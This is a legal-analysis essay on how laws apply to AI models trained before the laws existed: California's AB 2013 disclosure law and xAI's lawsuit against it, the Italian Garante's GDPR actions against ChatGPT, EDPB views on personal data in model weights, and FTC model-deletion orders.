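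An illustrator who suspects that xAI trained its chatbot Grok on one of her drawings might learn which sources to check from the disclosures required by AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. The law has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight releases.

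AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects the state's Attorney General to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. The state's Justice Department has requested money for enforcement.

### Systems no longer on offer

A company that launched an image generator in 2022 and shut it down in 2024 can't easily tell whether it must publish a summary of its training data. Section 3111 requires one by 1 January 2026 "and before each time thereafter" that a covered system "is made publicly available". If "is made publicly available" applies only to later releases, the first deadline covers everything released since 2022, including the discontinued image generator. If it also applies to the first deadline, the present tense suggests that a system needs a summary only if it was still available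 on 1 January 2026.

xAI takes the broad view, complaining in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law covers even models "no longer regularly used by consumers". By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *California Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes it as covering "current and future" systems.

The narrow reading seems better because California defends the law as a way to help people choose between AI systems, and nobody can choose a discontinued one. The 2022 date would still have a purpose under this reading, because it excludes older systems that people can still use. But the wording doesn't rule out the broad reading, and a developer with good records might find it easier to post a few extra paragraphs than to contest it.

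### Retraining and fine-tuning

A developer must also post a summary before releasing a "substantial modification". According to Securiti's *Assembly Bill 2013*, the Act defines the related phrase "substantially modifies it" as making a new version or other update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance. The definition expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning. A minor correction probably wouldn't qualify, but reinforcement learning that made an old model much better at programming would.

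This test is much easier to meet than the European Commission's one-third threshold for outside modifications. A company that fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1 for legal work and offered it to Californians could have to provide a summary even if the fine-tuning took less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model.

It is less clear what that company would have to disclose. Section 3111 first refers to data "used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests that the company has to describe only its own data. The next part refers to datasets used in the system's "development", which could include Mistral's, and the company may have no way to find out what those were.

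### The first summaries

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives a single description of the data for the company's systems. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, with datasets containing trillions of tokens. According to Popular AI, OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. A reader can't tell from the summary which data OpenAI used for a 2022 model and which it gathered later. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) also covers all of the company's language models in one document.

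Anthropic's summary is also general, though Sokhansanj found OpenAI's particularly so. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that both companies gave far less than a detailed account of specific datasets. xAI published its summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. The summary lists broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, and xAI maintains that the summary reveals no trade secrets.

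Many other developers had been waiting for these examples and will probably copy them, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). But the Attorney General could argue that a combined summary isn't enough. Section 3111 refers to the data used to train "the" system, in the singular, and readers learn little about any one model from a single starting date that covers many. OpenAI can describe models separately when it has to, as it did for the EU in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), though that may be harder for a model whose records are several years old.

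### Trade secrets as property

xAI's claim about trade secrets depends most directly on when it developed its models. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, all qualify. If California makes it publish them, the company argues, the state is taking its property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires.

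CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page supporting the law, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted material it obtained from other people. That doesn't defeat xAI's trade-secret claim, because American courts have accepted that a new combination of public information can be a trade secret. xAI's choice of sources could therefore be a trade secret even if every source is publicly accessible.

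#### *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. To sell pesticides, the chemical company Monsanto had to give research data to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency could use the data when it considered competitors' products and could disclose some of them to the public. Whether this was a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

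| Date of submission | Law at the time | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Promised secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Stated when the agency could use and disclose data | No |

Monsanto could not stop the programme even for the middle group of data. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that the Court accepted a system that sent companies to arbitration over the value of their secrets before they could go to court. AB 2013 has no compensation procedure, and xAI cites this as a reason to block the law.

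#### Data gathered before AB 2013

xAI didn't submit its data to California, so its case has no exact equivalent of the submission date. Sokhansanj looks instead at what the company could reasonably expect when it developed the information. xAI says that it started work in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024. Its models came out at different stages of the law's history:

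| Model | First release | Status of AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Not yet introduced |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Before the legislature |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | Signed, but not yet in force |
| Grok-4 | July 2025 | Signed, but not yet in force |

The claim is strongest for Grok-1 and weak for Grok-4, which xAI released ten months after the governor signed the law. Some of Grok-4's training data may date from 2023, but by July 2025 xAI knew that offering the model in California would soon require a summary of that data. The secret is probably worth more for newer models, however, since competitors would presumably learn more from the recipe for a current model than from the recipe for an outdated one.

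*Monsanto* only partly helps xAI, even for Grok-1. Monsanto lost on its oldest data because no statute at the time had promised secrecy, even though none had warned of disclosure. xAI replies that state and federal trade-secret laws gave it good reason to expect protection. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, answers that California has long required companies to disclose information such as the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware, and that a company in a new industry should expect rules to follow. Taken very far, that last argument would leave new industries with almost nothing to rely on. It is more convincing as a defense of requiring a general summary than it would be for requiring a complete list of sources.

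Drug companies recently lost a similar argument. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld an Oregon law on disclosing drug prices, partly because companies in a "highly regulated" industry could not reasonably expect secrecy. xAI urged the US Supreme Court to hear the drug makers' appeal in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), warning that this reasoning put any regulated company's secrets at risk. AI was hardly a highly regulated industry in 2023, so xAI can also argue that the reasoning doesn't apply to its early work.

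California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, and that companies can avoid it by staying out. Hattingh considers this argument much weaker for past releases, since a company can't undo its release of a model in 2023. The narrow reading of section 3111 would largely remove this weakness. If the law covers only systems still available on 1 January 2026, xAI had 15 months after the signing to withdraw Grok-1 and keep its data secret.

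#### The judge's answer

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in California refused xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement against the company during the lawsuit. He did not need to decide which expectations were reasonable. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found that xAI had not described its own specifically enough. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

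xAI could try to fill this gap with confidential evidence, as AI companies already do in copyright cases. It would still have to show that a high-level summary would reveal the secret. Only one federal appeals court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets, according to Musser. That was a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients, and a list of what is in a particular cigarette gives competitors much more than the words "publicly available data". If the Attorney General accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, Sokhansanj argues, xAI would have to explain why its own would reveal more.

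### Compelled speech

xAI argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak. The result may depend on how strictly the courts examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, California would have to show a compelling reason for the law and a very close fit between the two. Intermediate scrutiny, which courts apply to much commercial speech, requires a substantial public interest and a rule no more extensive than necessary. Courts are even more lenient with some requirements to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts.

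xAI wants strict scrutiny. It contends that the lenient tests are for companies that are already advertising, and that a company which has chosen to stay silent is in a different position. It also suspects California of trying to influence what Grok says by exposing supposed bias in its data. The state replied on appeal that facts that help people choose an AI system are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports.

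The judge largely agreed with California. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes his example of a consumer who, before relying on a model, wants to know whether it was trained on certain medical data. He found that the phrase about bias xAI had quoted came from a trade union federation, not from the statute or a legislator. He applied intermediate scrutiny and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, but did not find that it was likely to win, the standard for an injunction.

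California's disclosure law is harder to defend for old models. xAI argues that a training-data summary for a model few people use does little for consumers, so the law requires more than its purpose justifies. The state could answer that people still using an old model have the same interest in its data as users of a new one. It would have much more trouble justifying a summary for a model that nobody can use.

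Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling for xAI would undermine other transparency rules. Legislators could more easily limit the effects of a ruling on the takings claim, because they can let companies withhold trade secrets, as California did in SB 53, its frontier AI safety law.

### Vagueness

xAI's remaining claim is that developers can't tell what the law requires. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it has no way to know whether a high-level summary means 100 words or 100 pages. The judge noted that the company used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He also thought the list of twelve topics gave developers enough guidance for now, even though it isn't exhaustive.

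He left some questions open, including whether the law covers only data used in training or also data a developer considered during development. The answer could greatly affect the work involved for old models, since a company is less likely to have kept records of data it tried and rejected.

### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reported that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the disclosure duty remains in force.

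The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary protection from the law. If xAI loses, it can still present evidence about its actual datasets in the district court, which has paused the case. If it wins an injunction, California can still defend the law at trial. No court has yet issued a final ruling on any of the three constitutional claims.

### Is a look-back duty retroactive?

xAI calls AB 2013 retroactive because it reaches back to 2022. For a system still on offer, that description is mostly wrong. The developer must post a summary now, and if it does so properly, it owes nothing for having used the data in 2022. The duty concerns past events but doesn't make them unlawful or more expensive, except for the work of writing them up.

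The description fits much better if the law also covers systems withdrawn before 2026, because the duty would then arise solely from a release that had already ended. Under the *Landgraf* test for federal statutes, such a duty would be retroactive, though that alone would not make it invalid.

Publishing a secret also can't be undone if the company later wins in court, whereas a small fee can be refunded. Courts therefore have good reason to look carefully at summaries of old data, provided that the developer can point to a real secret in them.

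### When records are missing

xAI told the court that finding and summarising information about its datasets costs more the older the model is. AB 2013 lets developers give the number of data points in general ranges, with estimates for datasets that keep changing. Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, it has no express relief for missing records.

However, developers can write much of the summary without detailed records. A developer that scraped a large part of the web in 2022 can safely say that its data included copyrighted material and personal information, even if it kept no list of pages. A related California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often doesn't exist. This objection is much stronger against AB 412 than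 against AB 2013.

The dates and owners of particular datasets are harder to establish. A developer can look for them in old scraping code, storage logs, invoices and licence agreements, or in the published documentation of any public dataset it used. If it still can't find them, it is probably safest to give a range of dates and explain what is missing. That may not fully satisfy section 3111, but inventing a precise date could lead to a further complaint that the summary is misleading. Withdrawing the model now would not excuse missing the January 2026 deadline, though the developer would not have to prepare another summary for the next major update.

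## European data protection law and ChatGPT

When the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, it used the GDPR, which had already applied for almost five years. The GDPR requires an organisation to have a legal basis for processing personal data. The usual candidate for training on web text is "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent if the organisation needs the data for a lawful purpose and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh that purpose.

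### The restriction in March 2023

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats and may have exposed some subscribers' names and partial card details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order temporarily restricted all processing of data about people in Italy through ChatGPT. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people it trained on their data, had no evident legal basis for doing so, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT made false statements about real people. OpenAI then blocked access from Italy.

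On 11 April, the Garante listed nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete by the end of the month to get the restriction lifted. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required the company to:

- publish a notice explaining the training, and show it to users before they signed up;
- let users and non-users object to the use of their data for training;
- let people correct false information about themselves or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased;
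- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and choose consent or legitimate interest instead;
- ask users their age.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done all this, and Italians could use ChatGPT again.

None of the measures required OpenAI to retrain or delete a model. Opting out could keep a user's chats out of later training runs but could not remove them from a finished model. The duty to correct or erase false information came closest to affecting the weights. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that it corrected errors where possible, for example by fine-tuning, and otherwise kept the person's information out of the answers. Of the two, only fine-tuning changes the weights. As far as the Garante's published decisions show, OpenAI added new notices, forms and age checks when ChatGPT returned to Italy but did not retrain the model.

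### The €15 million fine

The Garante finished its investigation in November 2024. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), it fined OpenAI about 1.58% of the company's turnover for 2023:

| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| Legal basis for training, transparency and age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to run the public information campaign ordered in April 2023 | €5,680,000 |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach | €320,000 |

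It also ordered a new six-month information campaign, but again nothing that would change the models.

On legal basis, the Garante faulted OpenAI only for being unable to show that it had chosen one before it started processing the data. The company's first draft assessment was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch, and a later one had no date. Retraining would not have cured this breach, because OpenAI had to choose a legal basis before processing began.

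OpenAI replied that the GDPR had not applied to it before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, because until then it had no office in the EU, offered no service there and did not monitor people there. If that is right, a company could train a model abroad without following the GDPR and bring it to Europe afterwards. The GDPR would still cover what the company did with personal data from then on, including any left in the model. The Garante thought that OpenAI should have had a legal basis by the launch at the latest, and that it was reasonable to expect one earlier. It calculated the fine only for the four months after the launch, so it did not need to punish the earlier training.

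OpenAI said that it had launched ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected so many users. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, considered this an admission of negligence, because a company must comply with data protection law before it processes personal data and cannot wait to see whether its product succeeds.

### The annulment in March 2026

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that the company guarantee the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

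The court ruled only on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to that country's data protection authority, known as the lead authority, for processing that affects several countries. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024. Italy's Garante had opened formal proceedings 20 days earlier but did not issue its decision until November. It had referred the problems it considered ongoing, such as inaccurate answers, to Ireland and kept those it considered finished. The court held that the Garante should have referred everything. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national authorities, under which an unfinished case moves to the new lead authority.

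OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the court upheld the first without deciding the other nine. One of the undecided objections concerned the legal basis for training, so the ruling does not establish whether the training was lawful. The court also rejected the Garante's retroactivity argument, which was that the rules in force at the time of the breaches should determine who could punish them. It held that the GDPR had been in force throughout and that only the facts had changed when OpenAI gained an Irish base.

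*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that the ruling may have left nobody able to punish breaches from ChatGPT's launch. Ireland's authority as lead regulator comes from OpenAI's Irish base, which did not exist in the relevant sense when the conduct took place. The critique warns that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that a dozen European authorities are investigating, could avoid a fine in the same way by opening an EU office shortly before it is imposed.

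The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) instead expects the Irish authority to take over the case. The 2019 opinion supports this, since it says proceedings continue before the new lead authority. Other national authorities have also already sent Ireland their files on OpenAI. But the opinion is not binding, and until Ireland acts or the EU's Court of Justice rules on the question, OpenAI could contest Ireland's power over the launch period too.

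### Why old models have no exemption

The GDPR gave organisations two years, until May 2018, to make their existing data processing comply. Few developers of large language models could have used that grace period, because companies did not yet sell chatbots based on these models.

The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, which includes storing and using the data as well as collecting them. If a model from 2021 still contains someone's personal data, the company that keeps the model on its servers is processing those data today. A data protection authority can therefore act on the model's present use, as well as on any breach of the GDPR in the original training.

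### Do weights contain personal data?

This argument works only if personal data remain in the model. Unlike a customer database, a file of weights has no row for each person. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) nevertheless concludes that training data can remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that encoding information about a person differently does not stop it from being personal data.

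Some models plainly contain personal data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice in order to imitate it. For others, the EDPB wants a case-by-case assessment. It treats a model as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

- someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model;
- a user could obtain such data by asking questions, whether deliberately or by accident.

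The assessment must cover all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A general-purpose chatbot will probably have difficulty passing, since it can usually answer questions about politicians and other well-known people whose details were in its training data. A small model that sorts invoices is much more likely to pass.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that tokens, which are often only fragments of words, do not refer to a particular person, and neither do the statistical relationships a model learns between them. When a chatbot prints someone's address, the answer is personal data, but on this view the weights that helped produce it are not. People could then demand changes to the answers but not to the model, and unlawful training would not by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

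The Hamburg argument is persuasive when a person is mentioned once in trillions of tokens and the model can reproduce nothing about them, but it is much weaker when the model has memorised text and can repeat it word for word. A compressed photograph also shows no face until software decodes it, yet few people would say that it holds no information about its subject. Under the EDPB's test, both cases depend on what someone could realistically get out of the model. National authorities are supposed to take the utmost account of the EDPB's opinion, but the Court of Justice could still prefer Hamburg's view.

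### Models built with unlawfully processed data

In December 2024, six weeks after the Garante's decision on OpenAI, the EDPB adopted an opinion requested by the Irish authority. Part 3.4 considers what happens to a model if its developer had no legal basis for using the training data. It does not cover other breaches, such as failing to inform people that their data is being used.

An authority that finds a breach can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is not possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both.

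Any such order must be appropriate, necessary and proportionate. The EDPB lists four considerations: the risks to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the technical and financial feasibility of the measure, and the volume of personal data. An authority may also consider whether the developer could remedy the breach in another way, such as by retraining. Feasibility may favour the largest developers, since an order to replace a model is harder to justify if the model cost $500 million than if it cost $5 million. But the more expensive model may also contain data about many more people.

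Suppose a company in Lyon trained a language model in 2022 on web text that included two million posts from a debt-advice forum. In 2027 the French data protection authority finds that the company had no legal basis for using the posts. The model repeats some of them, including the writers' names, when given certain prompts. Retraining it without the posts would cost €5 million.

#### The same company uses the model

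In the EDPB's first scenario, the Lyon company runs its own chatbot on the model. If the authority orders it to delete the forum data, the company must stop processing that data in the chatbot. Deleting the posts from its training archive would leave the weights unchanged, so the company would probably have to retrain the model or remove the posts' influence in some other way.

Without such an order, the chatbot is not automatically unlawful. The authority has to decide whether training the model and running the chatbot have separate purposes, and how far the original breach affects the later use. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the chatbot, the authority should count the unlawful training against it, along with the fact that people seeking help with debts would not expect a chatbot to repeat their posts.

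If the company's records let it identify the forum posts, it can offer to retrain without them for €5 million, and an order to destroy the model before the company could replace it would look excessive. If it can't identify them, partial erasure is impossible and the authority may consider erasing everything. Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, by contrast, the provider of an old model may not have to retrain it if information about its training data is missing.

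#### A different company uses the model

In the second scenario, a bank licenses the model for customer service. The authority should examine both companies, because each must be able to show that its own processing is lawful. The bank did not scrape the forum, but it should have assessed the model appropriately before using it, including by checking where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach. The EDPB expects a more thorough check where the bank's use creates greater risks for the people in the training data.

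In 2025 the bank might have had little information by which to judge the model, since no authority had yet ruled on it and the AI Act did not require a public training summary for it until August 2027. After the French decision, the bank could no longer say it did not know about the breach. It would have to reconsider its use of the model, taking into account how serious the breach was and whether the model has filters that the bank cannot bypass. An order for the Lyon company to erase its copy of the model would not automatically apply to the bank's copy, though the company might have to tell the bank about the erasure.

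#### The company anonymises the model

In the third scenario, the Lyon company changes the model so that nobody can realistically obtain personal data from it before putting it to use. If the company can prove this, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training does not make that operation unlawful. The GDPR would still cover personal data that customers type into the chatbot, but the unlawful training would not affect whether processing that data is lawful.

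The authority can still fine the company for the 2022 training, and the EDPB does not rule out other corrective measures for that processing. Destroying the model would be hard to defend as proportionate once it no longer posed a risk to the forum's users, although a critic could object that the company would then keep a model it could not lawfully have built that way.

The company would find it much harder to prove that the model is anonymous. The EDPB does not accept a bare claim of anonymity, and approximate unlearning often leaves information that brief further training can recover. If the company published the weights, anyone could attempt that recovery, so the authority would have to count it among the means that someone might reasonably use.

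### Ireland, and orders against models

No EU authority appears to have publicly ordered a company to erase or retrain a large language model, though authorities in the United States and South Korea have ordered companies to delete other kinds of models. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* found in March 2026 that the Garante's fine had been the only final European decision about ChatGPT's launch period. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the Garante fined the chatbot company Character.AI €158,000 in July 2026 over privacy notices, late paperwork and the protection of minors, and mentions no order about a model. The Garante has also banned DeepSeek's service in Italy, but the company's downloadable weights remain in circulation.

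Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the most important regulator for large developers, because many have their EU base in Ireland. It has had more effect on future training than on finished models. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta began that training in May 2025, after adding clearer notices, an easier way to object, output filters, and measures to make people harder to identify in the data. In August 2024 the commission went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

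The commission has also opened formal inquiries into past training. In September 2024, it began examining whether Google should have assessed the privacy risks before training PaLM 2, a model it was already replacing with Gemini. In April 2025, it opened an inquiry into the use of public posts on X to train Grok. The Cross-Border Data Forum overview of March 2026 reported no final decision in either inquiry. It credited regulators with real changes to AI products but noted that informal agreements set no precedent for other companies.

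It is hard to know how an authority would apply the EDPB's proportionality test. Authorities may be unwilling to order the deletion of an expensive model, or they may have found that negotiation gets results faster. A developer can't safely assume that they will never use the power to order deletion, particularly for a smaller model that reveals sensitive information.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

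In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. *Digital autofocus* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes its two tracks, one for the AI Act and one for data and privacy law. In June 2026, ADVANT Nctm still treated the package's outcome as open. The AI Act amendments became law in July.

The Commission's original privacy proposal would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, subject to the usual balancing of interests. This would change little for most training, since the EDPB already accepts legitimate interest as a possible basis. A second proposed change, which would matter more to owners of old models, would create an exception for sensitive data, such as health information, that remain in a dataset or model despite efforts to keep them out. A company that found such data would have to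 remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent them from appearing in outputs or reaching others.

The proposal did not expressly make earlier training lawful. Under the EU's usual approach to new rules, the changes would apply to future use of a model trained in 2022, while the GDPR as it stood in 2022 would still govern the original scraping. The company might then be allowed to keep using the model with a filter but still be fined for how it built the model. It could argue for a lower fine under the principle that a later, lighter penalty applies. An authority might answer that the amendments changed what companies may do in the future but did not lighten the penalty for the earlier breach.

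## Orders to delete models built on unlawfully obtained data

Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required several companies to destroy models built with data they had obtained or used illegally. The laws it enforced predated the models, as the GDPR predated ChatGPT, but the remedy was new. Lawyers call it model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. The second name comes from disgorgement, a remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up illegal profits.

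### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 the consultancy Cambridge Analytica wanted to predict American voters' personalities from the Facebook pages they had "liked". It worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, whose app paid people a few dollars to answer survey questions and share their Facebook data. Kogan trained an algorithm on their answers and likes, then used it to score their friends, who had not taken the survey. The app gathered data on up to 270,000 users and 50–65 million of their friends.

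Half of the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data, so the app began promising not to download their names or other identifying information. It collected their Facebook user IDs anyway, which the FTC ruled deceptive in 2019. Commissioner Phillips writes in *Opinion of the Commission* that Kogan was an attractive partner because he already had an app. Facebook had announced in April 2014 that apps could no longer collect data about users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year.

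The FTC's *Final Order* required Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data and "any algorithms or equations" that came from it "in whole or in part", within ten days after the order took effect. The company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint, so nobody disputed the FTC's power to require this. In explaining the remedy, Phillips cites general precedents on how broad FTC orders may be, but gives no separate reason for destroying algorithms.

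### Everalbum

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. In 2017 it added a feature, on by default, that grouped photos by the faces in them. The company later told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. According to the FTC, that was true only for users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union. Everyone else had the feature on and could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them.

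Between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets to make four datasets for developing face recognition. It used technology developed with one of these datasets in its app and in a service it sold to businesses.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set three deadlines, which ran from the day the final order was issued:

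- 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts;
- 90 days to delete face embeddings (numerical descriptions of a face) of users who had not expressly consented to them;
- 90 days to delete any "affected work product".

The order defines affected work product as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users. Biometric information includes ordinary photographs of a face. The definition sets no minimum share of the training data, so a model trained on one user's photo among millions of public ones would be covered. Everalbum could keep an embedding if the user consented in time, but that definition has no exception for consent. The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and could keep material it would otherwise have to delete only if another legal duty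 required it, such as preserving evidence for a lawsuit.

Everalbum could hardly claim not to know that it had to keep its promises to users, but it had a better case that it could not have foreseen the remedy. It finished building the datasets three months before the Cambridge Analytica order, and the FTC had recently treated larger companies more leniently. Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, points out that earlier settlements had let Google and YouTube keep algorithms improved with illegally obtained children's data and let Facebook keep its face recognition technology. He welcomed the Everalbum order as a "course correction".

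The company survived the order. It had closed the Ever app in September 2020, before the settlement, and renamed itself Paravision in 2021. In a compliance report to the FTC, Paravision stated that it had confirmed all the deletions on time and that none of the technology it was selling had been trained on Ever data. It had used public datasets, photos of consenting employees and images bought abroad. The company also had more than 90 days to prepare, because the FTC announced the proposed order in January 2021 and made it final in May, which put the deadline in early August.

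### Kurbo, Edmodo, Ring and Rite Aid

The FTC repeated the Everalbum wording almost exactly in its next case, against the company formerly known as Weight Watchers, and later applied the remedy to other kinds of data.

| Case | Allegation | Models to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Kurbo (2022) | A diet app collected children's data without the parental notice and consent the law requires | Any developed even partly with the children's data |
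| Edmodo (2023) | An education company violated the privacy of pupils, some still in kindergarten | Any developed with the pupils' data |
| Ring (2023) | Amazon's security camera company unlawfully reviewed customers' videos | Any derived from those videos |
| Rite Aid (2024) | A pharmacy chain used face recognition unfairly | Any derived even partly from data connected with the system |

*America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022) quotes the Kurbo order, and CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool?* describes the two orders from 2023. The Kurbo and Edmodo cases relied on a federal children's privacy law, while the Everalbum and Cambridge Analytica cases relied on the general ban on deceptive business practices.

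The Rite Aid case differed from the others because the FTC objected mainly to how the company used a system it had obtained from a supplier. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, notes that the models Rite Aid had to delete may not have included the one it had used unfairly. Rite Aid also had to ask anyone who had received the data to delete it and any models built on it.

Outside the United States, South Korea's data protection authority ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a scoring model built on data about users of Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app.

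### OkCupid's photos and Clarifai's models

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other information. Clarifai's founder had asked for them, and some OkCupid executives were investors in Clarifai. The FTC alleged that OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow the transfer and that OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas spent years concealing it. The FTC began investigating after a newspaper report in 2019 and had to go to court to obtain information from OkCupid.

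The FTC settled its case against Match Group Americas and Humor Rainbow, the company that runs OkCupid, in March 2026. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids the two companies to misrepresent how they handle personal data and requires them to keep records and report on their compliance. It doesn't require anyone to delete data or models, and Clarifai is not a party to it.

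Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. The deletion appears to have been voluntary, since the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing and no public order required it, but it came just after the settlement, whose terms were drawing political criticism. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it deleted or how long they had been in use. It may have lost little, because a face recognition model from 2014 would have been far out of date by 2026.

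Trahan said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place". Joe Simonson, an FTC spokesman, called the matter a "completely baseless issue manufactured by Democrats". The FTC could have sued Clarifai, or made OkCupid ask for the models to be deleted, as it had with Rite Aid. It did neither, which suggests that it is less interested in the remedy than it was between 2021 and 2024, but one settlement is weak evidence of a policy. Deletion has had support from both parties in the past. The FTC issued the Cambridge Analytica order during Donald Trump's first term, and all five commissioners, from both parties, voted for the proposed Everalbum settlement in the last weeks of that term.

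### The FTC's legal authority

No federal statute expressly authorizes the FTC to order a company to delete a model. The FTC Act allows the agency to order a company to stop a deceptive practice, and the Supreme Court held in 1965 that such an order can be broad enough to prevent similar practices. An agency lawyer could argue that a company that keeps using a model built through deception is still benefiting from the deception, and that taking the model away makes repeating the deception less attractive. A company could reply that the deception ended when it stopped collecting the data, and that running the model deceives nobody.

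Whether deleting a model is called disgorgement also has legal consequences. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court held that one of the FTC's main powers to seek court injunctions does not allow it to recover a company's past profits. If deletion is a form of disgorgement, a court might apply the same limit. Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that it is not. According to Margot Kaminski's review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he sees deletion as an instruction about future behaviour that involves no payment, which makes it an ordinary subject for an injunction.

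His argument is plausible, but supporters of the remedy have made it harder to defend. Chopra wanted Everalbum to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Another commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, compared deletion directly with making companies hand back illegal profits. A company fighting an order could quote both commissioners to show that the FTC's purpose was to take away past gains.

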